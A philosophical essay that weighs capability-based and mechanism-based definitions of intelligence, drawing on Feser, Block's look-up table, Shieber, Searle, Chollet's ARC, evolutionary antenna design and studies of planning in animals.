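Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish two terms that people often use interchangeably. Human-level intelligence means thinking as well as people do, while human-like intelligence means thinking the way people do. A system could have either without the other. They think AI research has concentrated on human-level intelligence and neglected human-like intelligence, and they propose a definition of "True Intelligence" to correct this.

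Their definition has six components. A truly intelligent system combines information from several senses, has core directives that guide it, and keeps building and revising structures of knowledge called schemata. It also has many closely connected specialist parts and an orchestration layer that coordinates them. The sixth component, interconnectedness, is supposed to emerge from the whole, and they admit they have no independent measure of it. They present the definition as a stipulation and leave open whether the five components that can be assessed would be enough.

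They are also careful with the word "mimicry", which critics of AI often use as if it settled the question. They say a system mimics a capacity when it shows the outward signs of that capacity without the mechanism people ordinarily think it requires. One would check this by examining how the system is organized. A system that mimics a capacity might still be more useful than one that has it.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu's main complaint about performance-based definitions is that they don't help engineers decide what to build. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generate more than $100 billion in profit, which is no help to someone designing a memory system. But a definition can be good without being a set of instructions. The rule that the first runner over the line wins the race is a good rule, even though it doesn't explain how to train.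 The six components would be useful instructions only if a system needs them to be intelligent. Subasioglu and Subasioglu took them from research on human cognition, so they may describe only how humans achieve intelligence. Wang would probably say that their design copies humans more closely than intelligence requires.

### The argument from water

The philosopher Edward Feser has a better argument for defining intelligence by how a system works. He was responding to an early 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who took general intelligence to be the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They concluded that AI already has it, and that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*,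 Feser (2026) objects that they have confused intelligence with its effects. Water is clear, and liquid at room temperature. These features help people identify it, but they result from its chemical composition, which is what makes it water.

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People recognize intelligence by its familiar effects, such as mathematics, language and science.
2. In people, these effects come from an inner process.
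3. The word "intelligence" refers to that process, just as "water" refers to H2O.
4. Anything that produces the effects by a different process therefore only resembles intelligence.
5. Computers produce the effects by a different process.

If all five are true, computers are not intelligent, however well they perform.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which has some merit. In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical makeup. Many people agree with Putnam that it would not be water. Feser's own example is a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and announces that he has found some. He may be right, but he cannot establish that from his definition, because pyrite also fits it. Similarly, Feser says, if even a simulation could meet a definition of intelligence,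 then meeting it does not show that AI has more than a simulation of intelligence.

But many words do not work like "water". A sundial and a quartz watch have almost no mechanism in common, yet both are clocks because they tell the time. Chen and his colleagues think intelligence is this kind of "functional property", which different materials can support. "Intelligence" could also work like "jade", a name people kept using for two different minerals after a nineteenth-century chemist discovered the difference. If so, human thought may be just one kind of intelligence, and a complete account of it would not show that a machine that works differently lacks intelligence.

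Another problem is that nobody has found a mechanism that defines intelligence the way H2O defines water. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others, and could not yet say in general which procedures to call intelligent. His own explanation of why programs played the board game Go very badly shows how easy it is to guess wrong about mechanisms. He thought the difficulty was that a player has to divide the board mentally into smaller positions and analyse each before considering how they interact. Nine years later, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, although nobody had programmed it to divide the board in this way.

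Feser's side can reply that people talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its composition, and they were talking about H2O all along. Our ignorance of what intelligence consists of therefore does not prove that it consists of nothing in particular. This is a fair point, but it defends the third step of the argument in a way that undermines the fifth. Someone who did not know what water was made of could not have said whether an unfamiliar clear liquid had the same composition. Likewise, someone who does not know what human intelligence consists of cannot say that computers lack it.

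Feser thinks the essence of intelligence is a set of connected abilities: forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and drawing logical conclusions from those propositions. He denies that computers have these abilities because they respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings. He compares computers to stage magicians, whose methods could not produce real magic however convincing the show became.

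Drawing a logical conclusion can be understood as a result or as a process. Computers that prove theorems already achieve the result. Feser's argument requires a process that involves grasping what the propositions mean. But brain cells also respond only to physical signals, and people still grasp meanings. Feser can accept this because he believes that the human intellect is not purely physical. A reader who does not share that belief will want to know why the same objection does not apply to brains.

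The water argument shows that a mechanism-based definition makes sense, and that two systems could behave identically while only one was intelligent. Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that looks up stored replies makes the same idea more concrete. The water argument doesn't establish which of today's systems are intelligent.

### Could intelligence be a mechanism?

Barack and Jaegle think looking for the mechanism of intelligence is a mistake. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A mechanism, by contrast, is a set of parts and activities organized so that together they produce something. If the parts or their organization differ, so does the mechanism. If intelligence were a mechanism, two people with differently organized brains would have different intelligences. But people's brains vary, sometimes dramatically, and we do not want to conclude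 from this alone that their intelligence varies too.

The natural reply is that intelligence is a mechanism described in outline. This outline, which philosophers call a mechanism sketch, keeps what brains have in common and leaves out how they differ. Barack and Jaegle give three answers. First, a sketch is not a mechanism, and if it leaves out enough detail, the proposal may be no different from their own view that intelligence is a disposition. Second, systems that behave with similar intelligence may fit different sketches, so the original problem returns. Third, a sketch leaves out details of the agent, whereas they believe that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb only when someone connects them properly. A mechanist could include the context in the sketch, but contexts vary so much that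 one sketch is unlikely to fit them all.

The original argument succeeds against anyone who identifies intelligence with one exact arrangement of parts, but almost nobody does. Wang's definition covers any system that adapts under pressure, and the Standard View covers any animal that plans, however its brain is structured.

The first answer to the sketch is weaker than it looks, because a definition can omit physical details and still specify how a system works. For example, someone can sort a pack of cards by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. A computer can sort numbers the same way, so a description of the method need not mention hands or circuits. But it still excludes a person who sorts the cards by dealing them into piles, even though she ends up with the same sorted pack. This description is at Marr's algorithmic level, between the physical details and a bare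 statement of what the system can do. "Chooses actions by comparing their predicted results" is at the same level, so a definition that used it would not just define intelligence by what a system can do.

The second answer assumes that systems that behave with similar intelligence are equally intelligent, which Ben and Feser deny. The third assumes Barack and Jaegle's theory about context, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects that theory. Intelligence may still depend on a mechanism, but Barack and Jaegle have shown that anyone who thinks it does must say how much detail matters, and why. Feser and the defenders of the Standard View have not given a very convincing answer.

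### Mixed definitions

McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The definition concerns results, but the word "computational" separates thinking from other things that help achieve them, such as strength or money. A removal man who can carry a piano upstairs alone achieves more than one who can't, but by this definition they are equally intelligent if they are equally good at working out how to get it round the corner. Applying the definition therefore requires knowing something about what produced a success.

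McCarthy's requirement is mild because it does not specify what kind of computing the system must do. He thought chess programs lacked some of the mechanisms human players have and made up for them with far more computation, many millions of times as much in Deep Blue's case. He still said that programs which perform impressively with the mechanisms researchers already understand should count as "somewhat intelligent". Ana and Ben could probably both accept that.

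The part of the definition about goals is harder than it looks. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, asked how anyone can tell whether something has a goal. His answer, which Matuschak summarizes in *Rich Sutton* and which borrows from Dennett, is that a system has a goal when it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. Whether it has a goal therefore depends partly on who is looking at it and why. Someone who lives in a house sees the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while the technician who comes to repair it sees a switch and some wiring.

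In most cases that matter, observers will agree on whether a system has a goal, even though Sutton's test seems to let anything have one if somebody finds it convenient to say so. For example, a child can predict that a strong chess program will try to win, although even an expert cannot work out its next move by reading its code. The test also brings McCarthy's definition closer to a capability-based one, because it doesn't require finding a representation of the goal inside the system.

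François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a different mixture in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He was worried about a problem that Subasioglu and Subasioglu also raise. Nobody thinks an adult unintelligent for failing to answer questions about a subject she has never come across. But a low score on a test may mean that a system lacks an ability or only that it never met the material, and a high score may mean only that it did. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. For each task, the central part of his formula is

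generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge its designers built in, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Chollet gives more weight to more valuable skills and averages the results over a range of tasks.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both have priors of 0.1. The first needed 0.2 units of experience and the second needed 1.1. The first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. A test of their skill would give them equal marks, but on Chollet's definition the first is four times as intelligent at this task. The definition does not require reasoning, planning or any other particular process, so it restricts the mechanism less than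 Feser's does. But someone who sees only a system's answers cannot apply it, because they cannot tell from the answers what its designers built in or how much it practised.

Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles should be little help.

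For several years AI systems did badly on the ARC-AGI test. Then, in December 2024, the organization that runs it reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 76% on the first version, and 88% with far more computing power. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite a harder version released in 2025, ARC-AGI-2, as evidence against performance tests, because systems that had mastered the first version scored in the low single digits on the second. That evidence soon went out of date, as Meulendijks lists a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

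These results are straightforward progress if intelligence is defined by capability. They are harder to interpret under Chollet's definition, because a score measures how many puzzles a system solved and not how much it needed to learn first. OpenAI had used most of the public practice puzzles to train the version of o3 that was tested, and language models also learn from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. New puzzles make it harder to succeed by memory alone, but they do not measure the priors and experience in Chollet's formula. To measure those, a tester would need to know what went into the model's training, which companies seldom publish in full.

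## The look-up table: right answers from stored replies

A student who has memorized the answers can pass an exam without understanding the subject, which is why examiners write new questions. But new questions would not help if the student had memorized an answer to everything anyone could ask. That student would have what computer scientists call a look-up table, a list that pairs every possible input with a stored output. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine of this kind to argue that behaviour alone cannot make a system intelligent.

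### Turing's game and Block's machine

In 1950, Turing proposed his test, which he called the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages to try to tell a computer from a person. He wanted it to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. He did not offer the game as a definition, and he accepted that a thinking machine might be bad at passing for a person.

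Block turned the idea behind the game into a capability-based definition: intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He then described a machine that meets this definition. A huge team of programmers writes down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the second line. When the judge types another sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth.

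The machine would even seem to remember things. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The programmers have written one set of conversations for a judge called Pradeep, another for a judge called Michio, and so on for every name. Each set already contains the right reply, so the machine can give it without recording the name.

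Block's argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, then everything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity, at least for an hour.
3. The machine is not intelligent, because all it does is find a stored line and print it.
4. Intelligence is therefore not simply the capacity to reply sensibly. It also matters how a system produces its replies.

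The conclusion rules out only one way of producing replies. Block asks us to imagine meeting Martians, trading with them and enjoying their films, and then discovering that their minds work differently from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide for that reason that they were not intelligent. His own machine lacks a "richness" of processing, which may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more about it.

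Most people accept the third premise as soon as they hear it. Block supports it with a story about a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are therefore no evidence of Jones's own intelligence. Likewise, the machine's jokes and insights are those of its programmers. Block adds that he would still call the machine unintelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because what the machine does is so simple.

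Pruss (2024) describes a chess version of the look-up table that stores the best move for each of about 10^40 legal positions. It would never play a bad move, but Pruss denies that it would be thinking about chess. Ana, who called a chess program intelligent because of the moves it finds, could concede that good moves are not enough for intelligence. Or she could say that the table is intelligent, at least about chess, and reject Block's third premise. This second answer is consistent, though it sounds odd. Legg and Hutter's measure would also score a table purely on its results.

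McDermott rejects the third premise for a different reason. Suppose cognitive scientists one day write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she would. It could receive only a finite number of different inputs in an hour, so another program could automatically convert it into a table, without any team of writers. If the original program has beliefs, McDermott sees no good reason to deny them to the table, which is just a version of the same program that uses far more memory. One could answer that having a result written down is different from working it out. A printed list of square roots does not calculate them, even if a computer did so to produce the list. That seems right for square roots, but it is harder to be sure about a table that covers every turn an hour's conversation could take, partly because nobody has a clear idea of what such a table would be like.

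### How big the table would be

Suppose each conversation is 1,000 characters long, which is less than a page, and the alphabet has 30 symbols (the letters, a space and three punctuation marks). With 30 choices for each character, there are 30^1000 possible conversations, or about 10^1477, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

The programmers could shrink the table in two ways. If the judge types half the characters, they could store a single reply to each thing the judge might say, which leaves 30^500 entries, or about 10^739. They could also assume that the judge writes ordinary English, which excludes most of those strings because they are gibberish. English is so predictable that, by a common estimate, each extra character only about doubles the number of plausible texts. Together, these steps reduce the table to 2^500 entries, or about 10^150, which is still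 far too many. An hour's conversation is also much longer than 1,000 characters. Block's rough figure for an hour is 10^1,500 conversations, and McDermott's is more than 10^17,000.

Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* makes the same point with ordinary addition. A woman who cannot add sits in a room with a book. People pass her lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and she has to write down the totals. Book A has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels, until she reaches the total. Levesque thinks she is obviously looking up the answer, not adding. But Book A needs 10^200 entries, so every atom in the observable universe would have to hold 10^120 of them. A shorter edition with 10^20 of the answers would be useless, because it would have only a 1 in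 10^180 chance of including a randomly chosen list.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains the sums of all pairs of single digits and four short procedures for using them. The procedures tell her to add the right-hand column, write down the last digit, carry the rest and move one column to the left. With this book she can add any of the 10^200 lists, and Levesque says that if she memorizes it, she has learned to add.

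Levesque concludes that once a table is too big to store, the only way to get the totals is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. He counts any general procedure that does this as addition, however strange it looks. Conversation is much more complicated than addition, so he thinks it is even less plausible that anyone could fake it with a trick.

The addition example is more convincing than the conclusion about conversation. People call any general method of getting the right totals "addition" because the totals are what matter. But Block would not agree that every general method of producing sensible replies counts as intelligence.

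### What a successful test would show

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the Turing test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a real machine could not pass by looking up stored replies, and that a judge can establish this without inspecting its inner workings.

A judge sees only a sample of a machine's replies, and a small table could store any particular sample. But the programmers don't know in advance what she will ask. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to at most half of all the things a judge might type. The chance that it gets more than three-quarters right is at most about 1 in 500 if she picks 100 of them at random, and at most about 1 in 10^27 if she picks 1,000. Good results on a random sample are very strong evidence that the machine could also have answered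 most of the questions she didn't ask.

A table with answers to all those questions would have to be enormous. Shieber generously assumes that the universe can store 10^200 bits of information. Even a table that filled it would run out after about 670 characters of English, or 140 words, less than a minute of talk. If his storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the table would last for about 4,000 characters, still less than five minutes. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) later took into account the time signals need to travel to and from the store, which reduced the limit to about 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

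The judge must be free to ask any question. As Shieber points out, a transcript of a brilliant conversation proves little to someone who only reads it, since the judge may have kept to topics that the programmers had prepared. Published tests have the same problem, because a system could answer 5,000 known questions from a table with 5,000 entries, which would fit on any phone.

If a machine passes the test and a look-up table would be too large to build, the machine must be producing its replies some other way. On a popular view described in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011), we can explain how a program small enough to exist could hold an unrestricted conversation only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this view very interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because it seems to have the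 strange consequence that if a table and a compact program gave exactly the same replies, the program would be intelligent *because* it was compact.

The consequence is less strange if compactness is only evidence. A program's small size might show that it has a general method without being what makes it intelligent. That method may well have to involve concepts and reasoning, but the calculations about storage don't prove it.

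Aaronson uses the table to show that a computer could, in principle, pass the Turing test. Any conversation of limited length has only a finite number of possible versions, so the computer could look up its replies. Someone who thinks no computer will ever pass must therefore argue that passing would take too much time or memory, or that nobody could write the program.

### Why Block was not worried about size

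Block knew that his machine was probably too big to build, but he argued that an imaginary example is enough to refute a definition. If someone defined a vegetarian as a person who never eats beef, one could object that a person who lived on chicken would qualify, even if no such person existed.

Defenders of the definition could add a condition, so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Pruss suggests a similar change to the test, limiting the machine's memory to about ten times a human's. Block considers such a condition a surrender, because the resulting mixed definition depends partly on what happens inside the machine. Shieber agrees that the condition concerns the inside of the machine but thinks a judge can check it from the outside, given what we know about physics.

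Block also doubted that the condition would exclude every unintelligent machine. He imagined a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. It has no table of conversations, and it could keep going for a year as easily as for an hour. Block thought it was arguably unintelligent too, since it would only be doing physics. This example is much less persuasive than the table, because a computer that tracked every particle in your brain would also track whatever your brain does when you think. Block made a similar claim about a robot whose computer works out your replies from a theory of your psychology, but Shieber reports that Block later said this claim went too far.

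### Maudlin on language models

The philosopher Tim Maudlin revived the argument in a February 2026 comment on Daily Nous, in response to the *Nature* commentary that Feser also criticized, which defined general intelligence by the tasks a system can do. He objects that a large enough look-up table could do any task that involves typing, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He considers the table's impossible size "beside the point". In his view, large language models have merely shown that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs "need not be bigger than the visible universe".

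This is as strong an objection to the definition as Block's original argument. But the remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, and the table is no reason to think so. Even a model with a trillion numerical settings could not hold the table for a conversation of 1,000 characters. It can store answers to many familiar questions. GPT-4 could count 30 letters but had trouble counting 29, which suggests that familiarity sometimes matters a great deal. However, when a model correctly answers a question unlike any in its training data, it can't be looking up a stored answer. Anyone who still thinks it unintelligent needs to explain what it is doing instead and why that doesn't count as intelligence.

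Maudlin's second argument concerns evidence. He thinks we call other people intelligent because we have good reason to believe they produce their behaviour much as we do. A shopper can usually recognize real fruit at a glance, but if she knew the shop might also stock convincing imitations, she would be right to look more closely. In the same way, he says, it is not bias to consider that engineers built a chatbot and that it never grew up or went to school.

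This is a good reason to look more closely at chatbots, but it doesn't show what we will find. It also leaves open how similar to us a system has to be. Maudlin would be more willing to accept a silicon-based alien than a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Block's Martians might have evolved that way too, but it is not obvious why a system's history should matter if we already know how it works.

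### The Chinese room

People often mention Block's machine together with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a large rule book. People pass him notes in Chinese, and he follows the book's rules to write replies in Chinese characters. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they mean. Searle concludes that following a program, which is all a computer does, is not enough for understanding.

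Block's objection is to one very simple program, and he thinks some other machines that manipulate symbols could be intelligent, whereas Searle's objection applies to every program. The calculations about size therefore do not answer Searle, because he would say that a short, ingenious rule book leaves him as ignorant of Chinese as a gigantic one.

The usual reply to Searle is that he is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the book, and so become the whole system, and still not understand a word of Chinese. Levesque thinks this depends on the book, since memorizing Book B would teach someone to add but memorizing Book A would not. Nobody knows what a workable rule book for Chinese would contain, so Searle can't be sure that he could memorize it without learning the language.

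Searle could reasonably reply that the woman who has memorized Book B has acquired a skill, but that his question was whether someone could learn what symbols mean by following rules. Levesque admits that the woman may not realize she is adding, or even that the marks on the page are numbers. A person can therefore accept everything Levesque says about addition and still agree with Searle about Chinese.

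### What the word means and what a system is doing

Block and Shieber can both be right, because Block's argument is about what "intelligence" means and Shieber's is about what we can infer from a real system's behaviour. Suppose someone questions an unfamiliar program for an hour, on any topics they like, and it answers well throughout. If Block is right, good answers do not by themselves make the program intelligent. But the questioner still has excellent reason to think that it isn't reading its answers from a complete list, and can conclude that it has some fairly compact method that works for a huge range of questions.

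She can't conclude that the program uses a human method. Levesque mentions a way of multiplying large numbers, published in 1962, that takes far fewer steps than the one children learn at school. It looks quite different from the school method but always gives the same answers. Someone who saw only the answers could rule out a giant table but could not tell which of the two methods had produced them. Ben has the same difficulty if he wants the program to reason or plan in a particular way, and another hour of good answers may not help him.

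## Can a system that does not plan be more intelligent than one that does?

Ben cannot say that planning is enough to make a system intelligent, because the chess program he calls a calculator plans far more than any person when it searches through possible moves. He can still say that planning is necessary, in which case a system that never plans cannot be more intelligent than one that does, however good its results are.

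### What counts as planning

Planning is choosing an action by representing possible future courses of action and comparing their predicted results. A woman deciding how to get to the airport plans if she imagines taking the train, imagines driving, and picks the one she expects to get her there on time. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) define planning more strictly in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, requiring the planner to pick the course with the highest expected value. People can rarely check every course, since ten decisions with three options each allow 59,049 sequences, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion.

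A non-planning system produces its actions or results without comparing predicted futures. It may still learn by association, like the rat that presses a lever for food, whereas a chess program with fixed rules plans every move but learns nothing from one game to the next. A non-planning system may also react to changes, as a thermostat does when the room gets cold. Planning requires some standard for comparing results, but a system can have a goal without planning how to reach it, as the thermostat does by Sutton's test.

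The hardest systems to classify store a value for each action, based on how well it has turned out before, and pick the action with the highest value. Psychologists call this model-free learning. The stored value is a kind of forecast, but the system doesn't represent what would happen between the action and its result, so it is not planning in the sense used here.

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the two-step task, an experiment designed to distinguish model-free learning from planning. A person chooses between two pictures. Each picture usually leads to its own second screen but occasionally to the other one, and a second choice there may win money. Suppose she chooses the left picture, lands on the screen it rarely leads to, and wins. A model-free learner will tend to choose the left picture again because it won money. A planner will tend to switch to the right picture, which leads to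 the winning screen more often. People do some of each. However, some researchers argue that a more sophisticated model-free learner could produce the choices that look like planning.

### The argument in three steps

The case for saying that a non-planning system can be more intelligent goes like this:

1. Intelligence is effectiveness across a range of goals and conditions.
2. Some non-planning system is more effective across that range than some planning system.
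3. That non-planning system is therefore more intelligent than that planning system.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. If being rich is simply having money, whoever has more money is richer, however they got it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The first premise is a capability-based definition, which Ben rejects. If he thinks nothing can be intelligent without planning, he can answer this section's question without examining any system. The second premise is a factual claim, and one example is enough to establish it. A driver who carefully plans her route with a twenty-year-old map may arrive later than one who just follows the road signs. The reflex system in the earlier worked example also outscored a planner under one set of weights. A non-planning system that beat good planners across a wide range of tasks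 would be more interesting.

Planning could still be useful even if the conclusion is true. Some short basketball players are better than some tall ones, but height is still an advantage. Finding out how much planning helps would require comparing the same system with and without planning, and the argument doesn't include that comparison.

### Natural selection and the evolved antenna

Natural selection gets impressive results without planning. Organisms vary, some variations help their owners leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit them. No step involves a prediction, which can lead to poor designs. In a giraffe, a nerve that connects the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. The route was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and it lengthened little by little as necks did. An engineer who planned ahead would have moved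 the nerve. But natural selection also produced eyes, wings and immune systems, as parts of animals that no engineer can yet build.

Engineers have copied the method. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006, needed a new antenna. A contractor designed one by hand, with four wires wound into a helix. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues instead used evolutionary algorithms, which start with random designs, score each in a simulator, make altered copies of the best ones, and repeat this many times. The winning antennas looked like bent paper clips, and an expert would probably not have thought of them.

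Each satellite carried two antennas. In tests on a model of the spacecraft, two of the contractor's antennas were 38% efficient, one of each kind 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the contractor's took about five. When NASA then changed the mission's requirements, the team changed little in the program except how it scored designs. Within a month, according to NASA Tech Briefs, they had designed, built and tested two new antennas. One of these designs flew on the mission and became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

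Whether the program planned is debatable. It kept the antennas that the simulator predicted would perform best, which is close to planning. But it did not predict what further changes to a design would produce, so it had no way to identify a poor antenna that was only a few changes away from an excellent one. Natural selection is a clearer case of a system that does not plan, because it depends on how real animals fare and involves no prediction.

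### Adjusting for time and resources

Natural selection has operated for more than three billion years on an astronomical number of organisms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a definition of intelligence that accounts for the resources a system uses. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* starts from Legg and Hutter's definition and calls the ability to achieve goals "optimization power". It then describes two hypothetical agents with equal power, one of which needs far more resources than the other. The agent that needs fewer resources seems more intelligent, so MIRI suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used. Yudkowsky calls the result "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" means covering many kinds of problem.

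Natural selection ranks much lower by this standard. When Yudkowsky presented the idea on the blog Overcoming Bias, one reader objected that evolution is less slow and blind than computer scientists suppose, because it has evolved better ways of evolving, such as sexual reproduction and mutation rates that respond to stress. The reader considered evolution a "very alien intelligence". The reader may be right, but engineers who need ten years to produce a design still have a large advantage over a process that needs ten million.

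Dividing by resources doesn't always favour planners, because planning uses resources too. Suppose a delivery company tries out two systems for a day.

| | Reflex system | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Value of results | $80 | $95 |
| Cost of computing | $1 | $10 |
| Value divided by cost | 80 | 9.5 |
| Value minus cost | $79 | $85 |

The planner gets better results, but the reflex system gets far more for each dollar of computing. If we subtract the cost instead of dividing by it, the planner is ahead again. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, by Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, uses subtraction, defining the best way to plan as the one that maximizes the expected value of the plan minus the cost of the thinking. If the price of computing doubled, the reflex system would win by subtraction too, with $78 against $75.

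The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources "makes little sense", since there are many kinds of resource and results can depend on them in many ways. Another reader imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader and a phone that thinks like a second-grader with a thousandth of the resources. People would still call the supercomputer more intelligent, but dividing by resources would rank the phone far ahead. Division also gives an absurdly high score to anything that achieves very little with almost no resources. A simpler solution is to give both systems the same time and hardware and see which does better, as people do when they specify how long a chess program has to think. This works for programs but not for natural selection, which could not produce an animal like the giraffe in ten years.

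### Letting bad ideas fail first

Dennett's division of creatures into Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian explains why planning is worth the effort. A Darwinian creature dies if its inborn behaviour is bad. A Skinnerian creature (after the psychologist B. F. Skinner) can learn from its mistakes if it survives them. A Popperian creature (after the philosopher Karl Popper) can test actions in an inner model and reject bad ones before trying them. Dennett adds a fourth kind, Gregorian creatures (after the psychologist Richard Gregory), which also borrow tools for thinking from others, above all words.

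Suppose a creature faces ten possible actions, only one of which is good. If it tries them in random order, it will make four or five mistakes on average before it finds the good one. It can tolerate that if each mistake only means a missed meal. But if a mistake means falling off a cliff, nine out of ten such creatures will die on their first attempt, while one with an accurate inner model can reject all nine bad actions without moving.

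The model has to be accurate, though, and the creature needs time to use it. A driver who compared possible outcomes before braking for a child in the road would be worse at driving than one who braked immediately. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that planning is slow but can find good actions in situations the planner has never met, while model-free learning is fast but depends on past experience. People often plan at first and rely more on habit as they practise.

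Dennett argues that planning gives a creature an advantage over otherwise similar creatures that cannot plan. This is compatible with the three-step argument, just as height being an advantage in basketball is compatible with some short players being excellent.

### Apes, ravens and a learner that cannot imagine

Apes and ravens seem to be Popperian creatures in two well-known studies. In 2006 Mulcahy and Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose between the right tool and three useless objects, and sent it out of the room. The ape came back an hour later, or fourteen hours later in one version, and could use whatever it had taken. In 2017 Kabadayi and Osvath gave ravens a similar choice. The right object was either a stone that worked an apparatus or a bottle cap that the raven could trade with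 a person for food. The wait was as long as seventeen hours, and in some trials the raven could have taken a small piece of food immediately instead. Both pairs of researchers concluded that the animals were planning.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a simple learner that has no way of imagining the future. It stores a value for each object and a value for each action it can take towards that object. After every step, it updates both according to the same rule:

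new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what came next − old value).

Suppose the stone and the apparatus both start with a value of 0, and food has a value of 6. (Lind also subtracts a little for effort, which this example ignores.) The first time the learner puts the stone in the apparatus and gets food, the apparatus's value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time the learner picks up the stone, it leads to an apparatus with a value of 1.2, so the stone's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With enough practice, the stone becomes nearly as valuable as the food. The learner then usually takes the stone over the other objects, and over a small piece of food, without thinking about using it later. Animal trainers rely on the same effect when they teach a rabbit to work for the sound of a clicker.

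Lind ran each simulation with 500 imaginary animals. As in the real studies, they chose the right object much more often than chance would predict, and the ravens did better than the apes. The ravens had received more training, including experience with the useless objects, which the apes never got. A simpler learner that stored values only for actions never learned to take the tool and increasingly chose the small piece of food.

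The fit was not perfect. The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones, perhaps because people had raised them and they were used to experiments. The simulation fit worst for the last ape experiment, in which an ape got its reward for bringing the tool back and did not have to use it. Two new apes brought back the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the simulation predicted. Mulcahy and Call had added this experiment to rule out simple conditioning, and they took the poor results as evidence that the other apes had planned to use their tools. Lind replies that the connection between tool and reward was also harder to learn in this version.

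Osvath and Kabadayi had already answered other critics by defining flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind points out that the simulated learner meets this definition. It makes the choice that leads to a reward hours later, so it plans if planning is defined by its results, but not if planning means comparing predicted futures. People can therefore disagree about the word "planning" in the same way Ana and Ben disagree about "intelligence".

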